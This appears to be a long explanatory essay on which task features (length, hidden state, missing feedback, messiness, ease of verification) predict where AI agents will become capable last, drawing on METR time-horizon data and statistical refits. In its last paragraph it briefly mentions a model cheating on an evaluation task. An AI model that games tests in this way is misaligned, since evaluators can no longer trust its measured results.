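# Which task features predict where AI agents will become capable last

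## What it means for a capability to arrive last

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Agents are improving fast but unevenly. They finish some jobs that would take a skilled person weeks but fail others that would take an hour. To forecast their progress, we need to know which task features predict failure today and which of those will still predict it after several more years of improvement.

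Suppose an agent ports a program of several hundred thousand lines from one programming language to another, but then gets its user's expense claim wrong by putting a dinner under the wrong project and claiming for a train ticket that the company had already paid for. The port might have taken a team of engineers months, while the claim might have taken someone twenty minutes. But the old program shows exactly what the new one must do, tests expose most errors within minutes, and an engineer can undo any bad change. For the claim, the agent has to find out who was at the dinner and who bought the ticket. The form accepts wrong answers, and the accounts department may not notice them for a month.

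The example is invented, but researchers describe the same pattern. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein, who works on agent evaluation at the research non-profit METR, said that models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can solve, but still often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight.

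A task feature here means a property of the task that someone could state before any agent attempts it. "Hard for agents" is an accurate description of the expense claim but doesn't qualify, because it only restates the result, so nobody could use it to predict what will happen on a task that no agent has tried.

### Human time and the time horizon

Comparing a port with an expense claim requires a common scale, and most forecasters now use METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) orders 170 tasks, most of them in software, by human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete each one. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes.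 Writing a script to convert data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

How long a task takes a human depends a good deal on who does it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Like new contractors, these professionals start without prior context on the work. On issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore take a maintainer only ten or twenty minutes.

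Timing only the people who succeed at a task may also overlook how much expertise it requires. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for someone who can do them, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein accepted the point and said that METR wants to factor expertise out. He suggested that what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "problematic and mushy". A task can therefore be hard in ways that human time doesn't measure.

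An agent's time horizon is the human time at which researchers expect it to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by running the agent several times on each task and fitting a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

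If an agent has h = 4 hours and b = 0.6, a one-hour task lies two doublings below its horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A 16-hour task lies two doublings above the horizon, and the chance drops to about 23%. Setting P to 0.8 puts the 80% horizon ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below h. Since 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found roughly that ratio in their data.

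The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length must separate the tasks it reliably completes from those it reliably fails, and other task features may explain the difference.

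The shape of the curve relating task difficulty to human completion time is also an assumption. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing any curve in which difficulty never falls as human time increases. They found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

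### How fast the horizon is growing

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent progress has been faster. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

By the spring, METR's task set had too few hard tasks left to measure the newest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model failed so few of the tasks. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours on that task set as unreliable.

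METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They are based on a new set with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on The Information's coverage of the update, the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

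The doubling time is more reliable than the working-week figure. Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are estimates. Even in the old set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be off if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not test.

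### Level gaps, growth gaps and delay

People who say that agents are "bad at" tasks with some feature may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. They may mean that agents currently do worse on these tasks than on tasks without the feature. This difference at a single date is a level gap, and one test of one model can establish it. They may mean that agents improve more slowly on these tasks, which is a growth gap and takes results from several dates to establish. Or they may mean that agents will become capable of these tasks last. Showing this requires comparing the feature with every other feature and specifying how long a task an agent must complete before the feature counts as overcome.

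When there is a level gap and no growth gap, the delay is easy to work out. Let the horizon on ordinary tasks double every d months, and let the horizon on tasks with the feature be k times shorter and double just as fast. The shorter horizon then has to grow by a factor of k to reach where the longer one is now. That takes log₂(k) doublings, so

delay = d × log₂(k)

With a doubling time d of 3.6 months, a horizon ten times shorter means a delay of 12 months, and one a hundred times shorter means a delay of 24. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the same tenfold gap would have meant a delay of almost two years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the original results, uses this reasoning to argue that even large measurement errors have little effect on forecasts of arrival dates, because the trend is so steep. The same reasoning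 applies to task features, so a weakness that looks severe in a test may delay capability by only a year.

Most tests report success rates instead of horizons, but the logistic curve converts one into the other. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of ordinary tasks and on 40% of equally long tasks with hidden information. The log-odds differ by 0.81. Divide by a slope of 0.6 and the gap comes to 1.35 doublings, a horizon about two and a half times shorter. At the current pace that is a delay of just under five months. (This assumes the slope is the same for both kinds of task, which somebody would have to check. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a further reason for caution, since a doubling in that range stands for less real difficulty than a doubling above it.)

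A growth gap changes the picture, because the delay then depends on how far ahead one looks. If the horizon on tasks with the feature doubles every D months, with D longer than d, the delay in reaching a horizon of H, starting from a present horizon of h on ordinary tasks, is

delay = D × log₂(k) + (D − d) × log₂(H/h)

The second term grows with every further doubling. With k = 10, d = 3.6, D = 7.2 and a starting horizon of one working week (40 hours), tasks with the feature reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 31 months after ordinary tasks do. For a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the delay is about 44 months. With equal growth, it would be 12 months in both cases.

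The feature that most reduces agents' horizon today may therefore not be the one that reduces it most later. Suppose the horizon on ordinary tasks doubles every four months. Feature A cuts the horizon by a factor of 16 but leaves its growth rate unchanged, while feature B halves the horizon and makes it double only every eight months. Tasks with A reach today's ordinary horizon in 16 months, and tasks with B reach it in 8. Both take 24 months to reach four times that horizon. To reach 16 times that horizon, tasks with A take 32 months and tasks with B take 40. A benchmark run today would show A as the greater obstacle, even though tasks with B reach the longest of these horizons last.

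*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes both kinds of claim about real work. Naam compared the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google found on their own staff's tasks with those METR's chart would imply for the same models, and found the companies' figures 33 and 41 times shorter. If growth were equal, that would amount to a delay of 18 or 19 months. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts, in which case the delay is longer and still growing. The level gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. The growth gap rests on four months of data from one company, and the METR side of the comparison is extrapolated from scores on a general index of capability, so it is much too early to put a number on D.

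### The candidate features

Researchers and forecasters have proposed many features that might hold agents back. Seven recur:

- Length: the task takes a person a long time and does not split into independent pieces. Reconciling a year's accounts is long in this sense, since a slip in March spoils the total in December. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are, by METR's definition, a one-hour task done a thousand times.
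- Hidden state: facts that the instruction leaves out decide the right action, and the agent must find, infer or remember them. An agent that books a meeting room may need to know that one guest uses a wheelchair, which only an email from last month mentions.
- Timing dependence: the outcome depends on when the agent acts, because the situation changes while it works. In an online auction a good bid is worthless a minute after the close.
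- Novelty: this can mean an unfamiliar setting, such as a company's private programming language that no public text describes. It can also mean the need for an idea not found in known work, as when every published method of proving a theorem fails. An agent might cope well with one and badly with the other.
- Missing feedback: little during the task tells the agent how well it is doing, or the news comes late or is vague. METR's recent tasks that call for judgment, such as choosing a promising research direction, have this feature.
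- Irreversible mistakes: one wrong action does lasting harm. An agent can correct a draft email as often as it likes, but not an email that it has sent to ten thousand customers.
- Need for a world model: the agent must keep an internal record of how things stand and how its actions will change them. To reorganise a firm's shared folders it has to know where every file now is and which links the next move will break.

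These features tend to occur together. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task is long, has hidden state and requires a world model. But tasks can take people a long time for other reasons, so two eight-hour tasks may have little else in common. One of METR's hardest tasks is to break a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, and Rein said in the AXRP interview that its difficulty comes more from the expertise it requires than from a long series of actions.

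Because these features overlap, it is hard to tell which of them causes failures. If long tasks usually have hidden state as well, failures caused by hidden state will look like effects of length on a chart of failures against length. Kwa and colleagues' messiness score, which counts how many of 16 such features a task has, has a similar problem, since a single total cannot show which features caused the failures. METR's main task set has the opposite limitation, because it leaves out much of the hidden state and vague feedback of ordinary work. Its designers made the tasks self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a program can check, which rules out tasks like the expense claim.

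## Task length as a predictor of failure

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database in twenty steps and gets each step right 97% of the time. If a single bad step spoils the result and the steps fail independently, the agent succeeds with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With forty steps its chance drops to 30%.

### Ord's half-life model

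In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this arithmetic to METR's results. Let s be the chance that an agent gets through one minute of work, as measured by human time. To complete a task of t minutes it must get through all of them, so P = sᵗ. Since P is one half at the 50% horizon h, s equals 2^(−1/h). Substituting gives

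P = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. The chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is called the hazard. Under this formula the hazard is constant, so an agent is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute, if it gets that far, as in the first. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

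The horizon at any other success rate p follows by solving for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent that completes tasks of length h 50% of the time would complete tasks of length 0.32h 80% of the time and tasks of length 0.0145h, or about h/69, 99% of the time. An agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to three and a half minutes. Raising its 99% horizon to four hours would take 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the current pace.

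The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's figures show a larger drop. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15, a factor of about four. For two later models, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 92 and 20 minutes for o3, a factor of 4.6, and 137 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 5.5.

This is weaker evidence against Ord than it looks, because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It calculates both horizons from one two-parameter curve, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon (METR, 2026, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*). Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve too. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter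 than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had therefore more than doubled the ratio between the two horizons.

### Other curves

A better test of the constant hazard uses the whole curve. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail over time. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

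P = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in the half-life model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to what METR reports. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant hazard was probably wrong. He was convinced by κ being significantly below 1 for every model, rather than by the better fit, which a more flexible curve always gives.

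Long tasks might also fail for a different reason. The more steps a task has, the likelier it is that one of them is very hard. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, built a curve from this idea alone. Draw t random numbers for the task and h for the agent, and count a success if the highest number of all belongs to the agent. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so

P = h / (h + t)

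This model is METR's logistic curve with its slope fixed at ln 2, or about 0.69, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. When Hilton ran METR's code, the slopes for AI models were between 0.49 and 0.78, mostly a little below 0.69, as one would expect if errors in the human times flatten the curve. Hilton pointed out that Ord's model doesn't account for agents recovering from small errors, and that his own doesn't account for agents failing at steps easier than the hardest one.

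For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the four curves give these results:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3 minutes 29 seconds | 6% |
| Hardest step | 60 minutes | 2 minutes 25 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | 48 minutes | 71 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |

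The last three would be hard to tell apart on tasks of an hour or more, and METR's data isn't enough to distinguish them. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. But the 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of 17, and Ord found that the fitted Weibull curve's 99% horizon was only a twentieth of the fitted logistic's. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR has 228.

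Nobody therefore knows how far behind agents are on work that allows only one failure in a hundred. The curves in the table imply a delay of 22 to 37 months at the current pace, if the gap stays the same size. There is some evidence that it does. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times at 50% and 80% success (212 and 213 days), and Hamilton found that newer models had lower hazards but no consistent change in κ. Agents would then be behind on high-reliability work but improving at the same rate, which is a level gap without a growth gap. The matching doubling times are only modest support for this, because both come from the same fitted curves.

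### Easy and hard tasks of equal length

Hamilton took the lower value of κ for people as a sign that they are better at correcting their mistakes as they work. But he compared success rates on tasks of different lengths and didn't observe when in a run each agent failed. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if no agent recovers from a mistake.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for some agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Averaged over both groups, the agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. It fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy group. In the averages, its hourly chance of failing therefore appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to about 4% after the eighth, even though it is constant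 within each group.

The comparison with people also has more than one possible explanation. In 2025 Ord noted that METR's human participants succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 6%. They may have been good at recovering from mistakes, but pooling people of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

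Repeated attempts give more direct evidence of a mixture. METR typically runs each model eight times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if success depended only on task length and random slips, as METR's curve assumes, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, mostly because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual figure was 83%, so whether an agent succeeds depends much more on which task it gets than on luck during the attempt.

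Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the difficulty of each task and found that differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length had a large effect on the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes if every task had average difficulty for its length, but under one minute for tasks drawn at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model, which also assumed random tasks, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the human completion times for differences in difficulty.

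That objection also limits what the repeated runs can show. If METR records a six-hour task as a two-hour one, agents will fail it consistently, and it will look like an unusually hard two-hour task. Such errors are common, as METR found that only about 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. So other task features can explain at most the part of the spread that these errors don't cause.

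Task length probably leaves something for other features to explain. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) refines the model of a task as a chain of steps by letting the chance of passing each step depend on the steps before it. This removed one pattern in the errors of METR's curve, which were similar within certain groups of models. But certain groups of tasks still turned out easier together, or harder together, than predicted. Ududec didn't know whether this came from METR's choice of tasks or from something missing in his model.

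### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience at METR, suggests several things that models might lack. METR's success rates alone can't distinguish between these hypotheses, but each implies a different experimental result.

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks require more judgment. A one-minute coding task might be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month-long one may involve working out what a client wants. If this is why agents fail, they should do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones when the specification is exact, as in porting a program.

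Longer tasks may also need narrower expertise. Many of METR's long tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning, where the necessary know-how is hard to find on the web. If lack of expertise is why agents fail at long tasks, giving them an expert's notes should help a great deal, and failures should depend more on the subject than on the length. According to the post, this probably doesn't explain METR's results, since models know these fields well, but it may matter more in other work.

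The third possible cause is Ord's random slips. These should occur at different points on different attempts, and an agent that restarts from just before a slip should usually get past it. Slips must cause some failures, but the agreement between repeated runs suggests that they are not the main cause. A single slip rate also could not explain why horizons differ between domains.

Agents may also drift during long tasks. A 16-hour task can run to tens of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers have probably trained models mostly on much shorter tasks. Agents may be less competent in such unfamiliar conditions. Their early mistakes may also lead to later ones, because a language model continues the text in front of it, which now includes those mistakes. If so, agents should fail more often as a run goes on, and deleting the mistakes from their record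 should help. Hamilton's falling hazard seems to contradict this, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a rising hazard within each run.

Finally, agents may manage their time badly. An agent can write a short function without a plan, but in an eight-hour machine learning experiment it has to divide its time and computing power between ideas to get the best result. Models tend to misjudge how long their own work takes and to persist with failing approaches. If poor time management contributes to failure on long tasks, a simple program that sets deadlines and forces a change of approach should help on those tasks and make little difference on short ones.

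These explanations imply different forecasts. If agents fail because of slips, drift or bad planning, then length itself is the obstacle, and even a perfectly specified port should become harder as it gets longer. If they fail for lack of judgment or expertise, length is mostly a proxy for how much of either a task requires. An agent that completes week-long ports could then fail at a twenty-minute task that needs a lot of judgment, and forecasters couldn't tell from a growing horizon on well-specified tasks when agents will succeed at it.

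### Where difficulty stops rising with length

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 re-analysis shows how closely length tracks difficulty at each point on the scale. They used item-response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimates an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks:

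P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βθ)))

In this formula, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. Nguyen and Fithian split each task's difficulty into a part that depends on human time, a part shared with similar tasks, and a part unique to that task. They modeled the first part with a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can bend to fit the data. METR's method assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale of time.

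This spline is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so something other than length decides success in that range. To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The new curves did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves and the straight line nearly coincide.

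The flat stretch therefore matters little for measuring today's agents, but there could be another among longer tasks. The tasks in this set end at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty stayed flat between tasks that take a working week and those that take a working month, the horizon could quadruple with very little real progress, while a steep rise would make steady progress look like a slowdown.

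### What errors in human times change

In ErnestScribbler's check of November 2026, errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely changed the doubling time. If every task took 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be 2.3 times longer and the growth rate would stay the same. At the current pace, the error would move a forecast date by a little over four months. Moss let difficulty vary between tasks of equal length and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, which is also close to METR's.

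It is unclear whether the measured horizons are too high or too low. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28% to 47%. But the longest times in any noisy set are likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for noise cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of 60% or none at all.

Length thus predicts difficulty well over a wide range, from seconds to a day or more, and is a good measure of how fast agents are improving, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two three-hour tasks an agent will complete. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public, almost entirely because this removed a few long research-engineering tasks. On four of these, the model's predecessor had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts,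 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. They are optimisation tasks, which the model does particularly well, and an agent can measure whether each change it makes has helped. Fast, exact feedback may explain the improvement better than length does, though four tasks are too few to establish this.

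## Rating tasks and comparing domains

Two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ in whether an agent can check its work, whether it can undo a mistake, and how much it has to find out for itself. Researchers can easily learn which of these differences matter by taking tasks that agents have already attempted, rating each one on these properties, and seeing whether the ratings explain successes and failures that length doesn't.

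### METR's 16 messiness factors

METR tried this in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that agents struggled with the untidy details of real work, so they wrote down 16 such details. Two contractors and a researcher then marked each one as present or absent in every task except the very short ones. The definitions in METR's appendix fall roughly into six groups:

- Origin: the task comes from real life or represents a complete real task, and nobody has simplified it.
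- Costly mistakes: the task uses up a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; or a fairly weak professional would have a good chance of making an irreversible mistake early on.
- A changing or confusing situation: things change even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; the agent must coordinate with others or run several processes in real time; or an opponent exploits its weaknesses.
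- Vague success: a program can't do all the scoring; the instructions leave out some of the scoring criteria; a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for the obvious purpose; or the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer.
- Missing knowledge: the agent has to seek out information it couldn't have known beforehand, or an unusual constraint makes a routine task much harder.
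- Self-modification: the agent has to modify itself or build itself a new tool, or it has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks.

A task's messiness score is the number of messiness factors it has, out of 16. In the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

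Kwa and colleagues compared these scores with each task's excess success rate, which is the observed success rate minus the rate expected from the task's length. Each additional factor lowered the excess success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, and the score explained about a quarter of the variation. If an agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, one more factor lowers that chance to 42%, which corresponds to a horizon about a third shorter and, at the current pace, a delay of two months. Five more factors, roughly the difference between an average task and the messiest in the set, lower the chance to under 10%, which corresponds to a delay of a little over a year. These delays assume that an estimate from 2025 models still holds and that agents improve as fast on messy tasks as on cleaner ones.

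The second assumption has some support. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in the messier half. Success rates were lower in the messier half, but there was no visible difference in growth. However, equal gains in percentage points could conceal a moderate difference in how fast the horizons grew. For example, a rise from 10% to 50% is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, while a rise from 40% to 80% is a gain of 1.8.

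The choice of factors also biases the result. Kwa and colleagues included only factors they expected to affect agents' performance, and they acknowledged that this partly selected for weaknesses of the models of the time. The measured effect is therefore probably too large, and the score should predict performance less well for models released much later.

A feature that seems likely to make a task harder for AI agents can make it easier. In one small experiment, METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research papers and made it messier by replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removing the name of the relevant report from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document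 had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that phrase to search for, it looked more widely.

### Whether the messy half is the realistic half

For critics, the gap in success rates matters more than the parallel trends. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin pointed out that no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argued that this chart should have been the headline result, because METR had designed the messiness factors to capture how real work differs from its tests.

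However, the 30% figure doesn't account for task length. Messier tasks in the set tend to be longer, which alone would make agents do worse on them. Success on messier tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points, so the best rate must have been at least 40%. But the messier half may also be less messy than Witkin's argument implies. Even its messiest tasks have only half of the factors, and none requires working with other people, so agents could do considerably worse on real work than they did on this half.

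METR concedes much of Witkin's point. In its answers to common questions, it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, agents often wrote working code that was unusable as written because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, gave a reason to expect the problem to persist. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so to avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than AI companies build for training.

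Kwa still stood by the long-run growth rate, but wrote that there was too little data for some analyses of task subsets. Splitting the tasks by messiness and then by length leaves few in each group, so a moderate difference in growth rates between groups could have gone unnoticed in 2025.

### Greenblatt's hypothesis

Counting 16 factors gives a missing answer key and an active opponent equal weight. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a more specific explanation in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. According to him, agents do best on software engineering tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources and don't require many new ideas. As of March 2026, he tentatively put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. If horizons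 on both kinds of task grow at the same rate, a factor of 20 means that METR's kind lags by almost 16 months.

Easy verification helps in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks they can check automatically, and an agent that can check its own work can keep correcting it. For example, an agent building a large program can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this thousands of times. Bad decisions along the way then slow the agent down but rarely ruin the result. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. He distinguishes tasks the agent can check itself, tasks only the developers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check, and he suspects that most of the drop in performance comes between the first two.

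This loop helps an agent less when a task requires ideas. An agent can improve a program made of a thousand small pieces of routine work one test at a time, but if the whole program depends on a clever algorithm, small corrections to a bad design may never lead to a good one.

Greenblatt's own trials fit this account. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take between 3 and 30 person-years, and judged that they completed between 3 and 12 months' worth of useful work on them. He also gave them an AI research task that required improving something already well optimised. On that task they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. The comparison is informative because the research task was as easy to verify as the software projects, but it covers only three tasks, and the amounts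 of progress are one person's estimates.

Greenblatt also suggests a growth gap, because in his experience agents have poor judgment in many domains and it is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He attributes this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, which he thinks has been improving two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If the horizon on tasks that depend on judgment grew only at that rate, it would double every 7 to 11 months rather than every 3.6. But he expected unusually fast progress in pretraining in 2026, so he thought the gap might soon narrow.

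METR has given a similar explanation for why agents do better on MirrorCode, a software benchmark with precise, checkable specifications, than on METR's main task set. Some tasks in that set are much easier to check than others, and if this explanation is right, agents might do better on them too.

### A search that found almost nothing

In June 2026 a researcher using METR's data looked for that pattern. The researcher placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to score the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. These included whether the agent could check its exact score with little effort, whether it could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, whether a team of people could finish much faster than one person, and whether the agent would be likely to abandon a partly working solution and start again.

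The researcher compared these ratings with how much harder each task was for agents than its length suggested. For example, for a model with a six-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's curve predicts success on 65% of attempts at a three-hour task. If the model succeeds in two of six runs, or 33%, it falls short by about 31 points, which is its residual. If three other models have residuals of 25, 10 and −6 points on the same task, the average is 15, so the task is noticeably harder for agents than other three-hour tasks. The actual analysis averaged the residuals of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

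The researcher named three factors in advance as the most promising. One was a version of Greenblatt's hypothesis without the restriction to software. It covered tasks that require no novel ideas and where the agent can check at least a good approximation of its score using few resources. Another covered tasks that an agent can solve either by improving its score in small steps with known methods or by carrying out a well-known procedure. All three factors had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction.

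A longer list of factors did little better. Only one factor, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely passed on one of three statistical measures. The threshold was strict because the researcher was testing many factors. If 25 factors had no effect, tests at the usual 5% level would still produce about one false positive on average. But few factors would have passed even without the stricter threshold.

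This counts somewhat against Greenblatt's hypothesis. He expects the largest drop between tasks that agents can check for themselves and tasks that only the developers can check, and METR's set contains both, even though every task in it has an automatic score. One defence is that his factor of 20 comes from enormous projects. Thousands of rounds of testing and repair may matter far more on a year-long project than on METR's tasks, which take at most about 30 hours.

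The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of software task than others, and gave several reasons why the analysis could have missed this difference. The yes-or-no factors don't capture differences of degree, and some have vague definitions. GPT-5.4 couldn't see model solutions, and the researcher checked only some of its ratings. The residuals are noisy because they include every error in the human times, and because a model that cheats on a task scores zero even if it could have solved it honestly.

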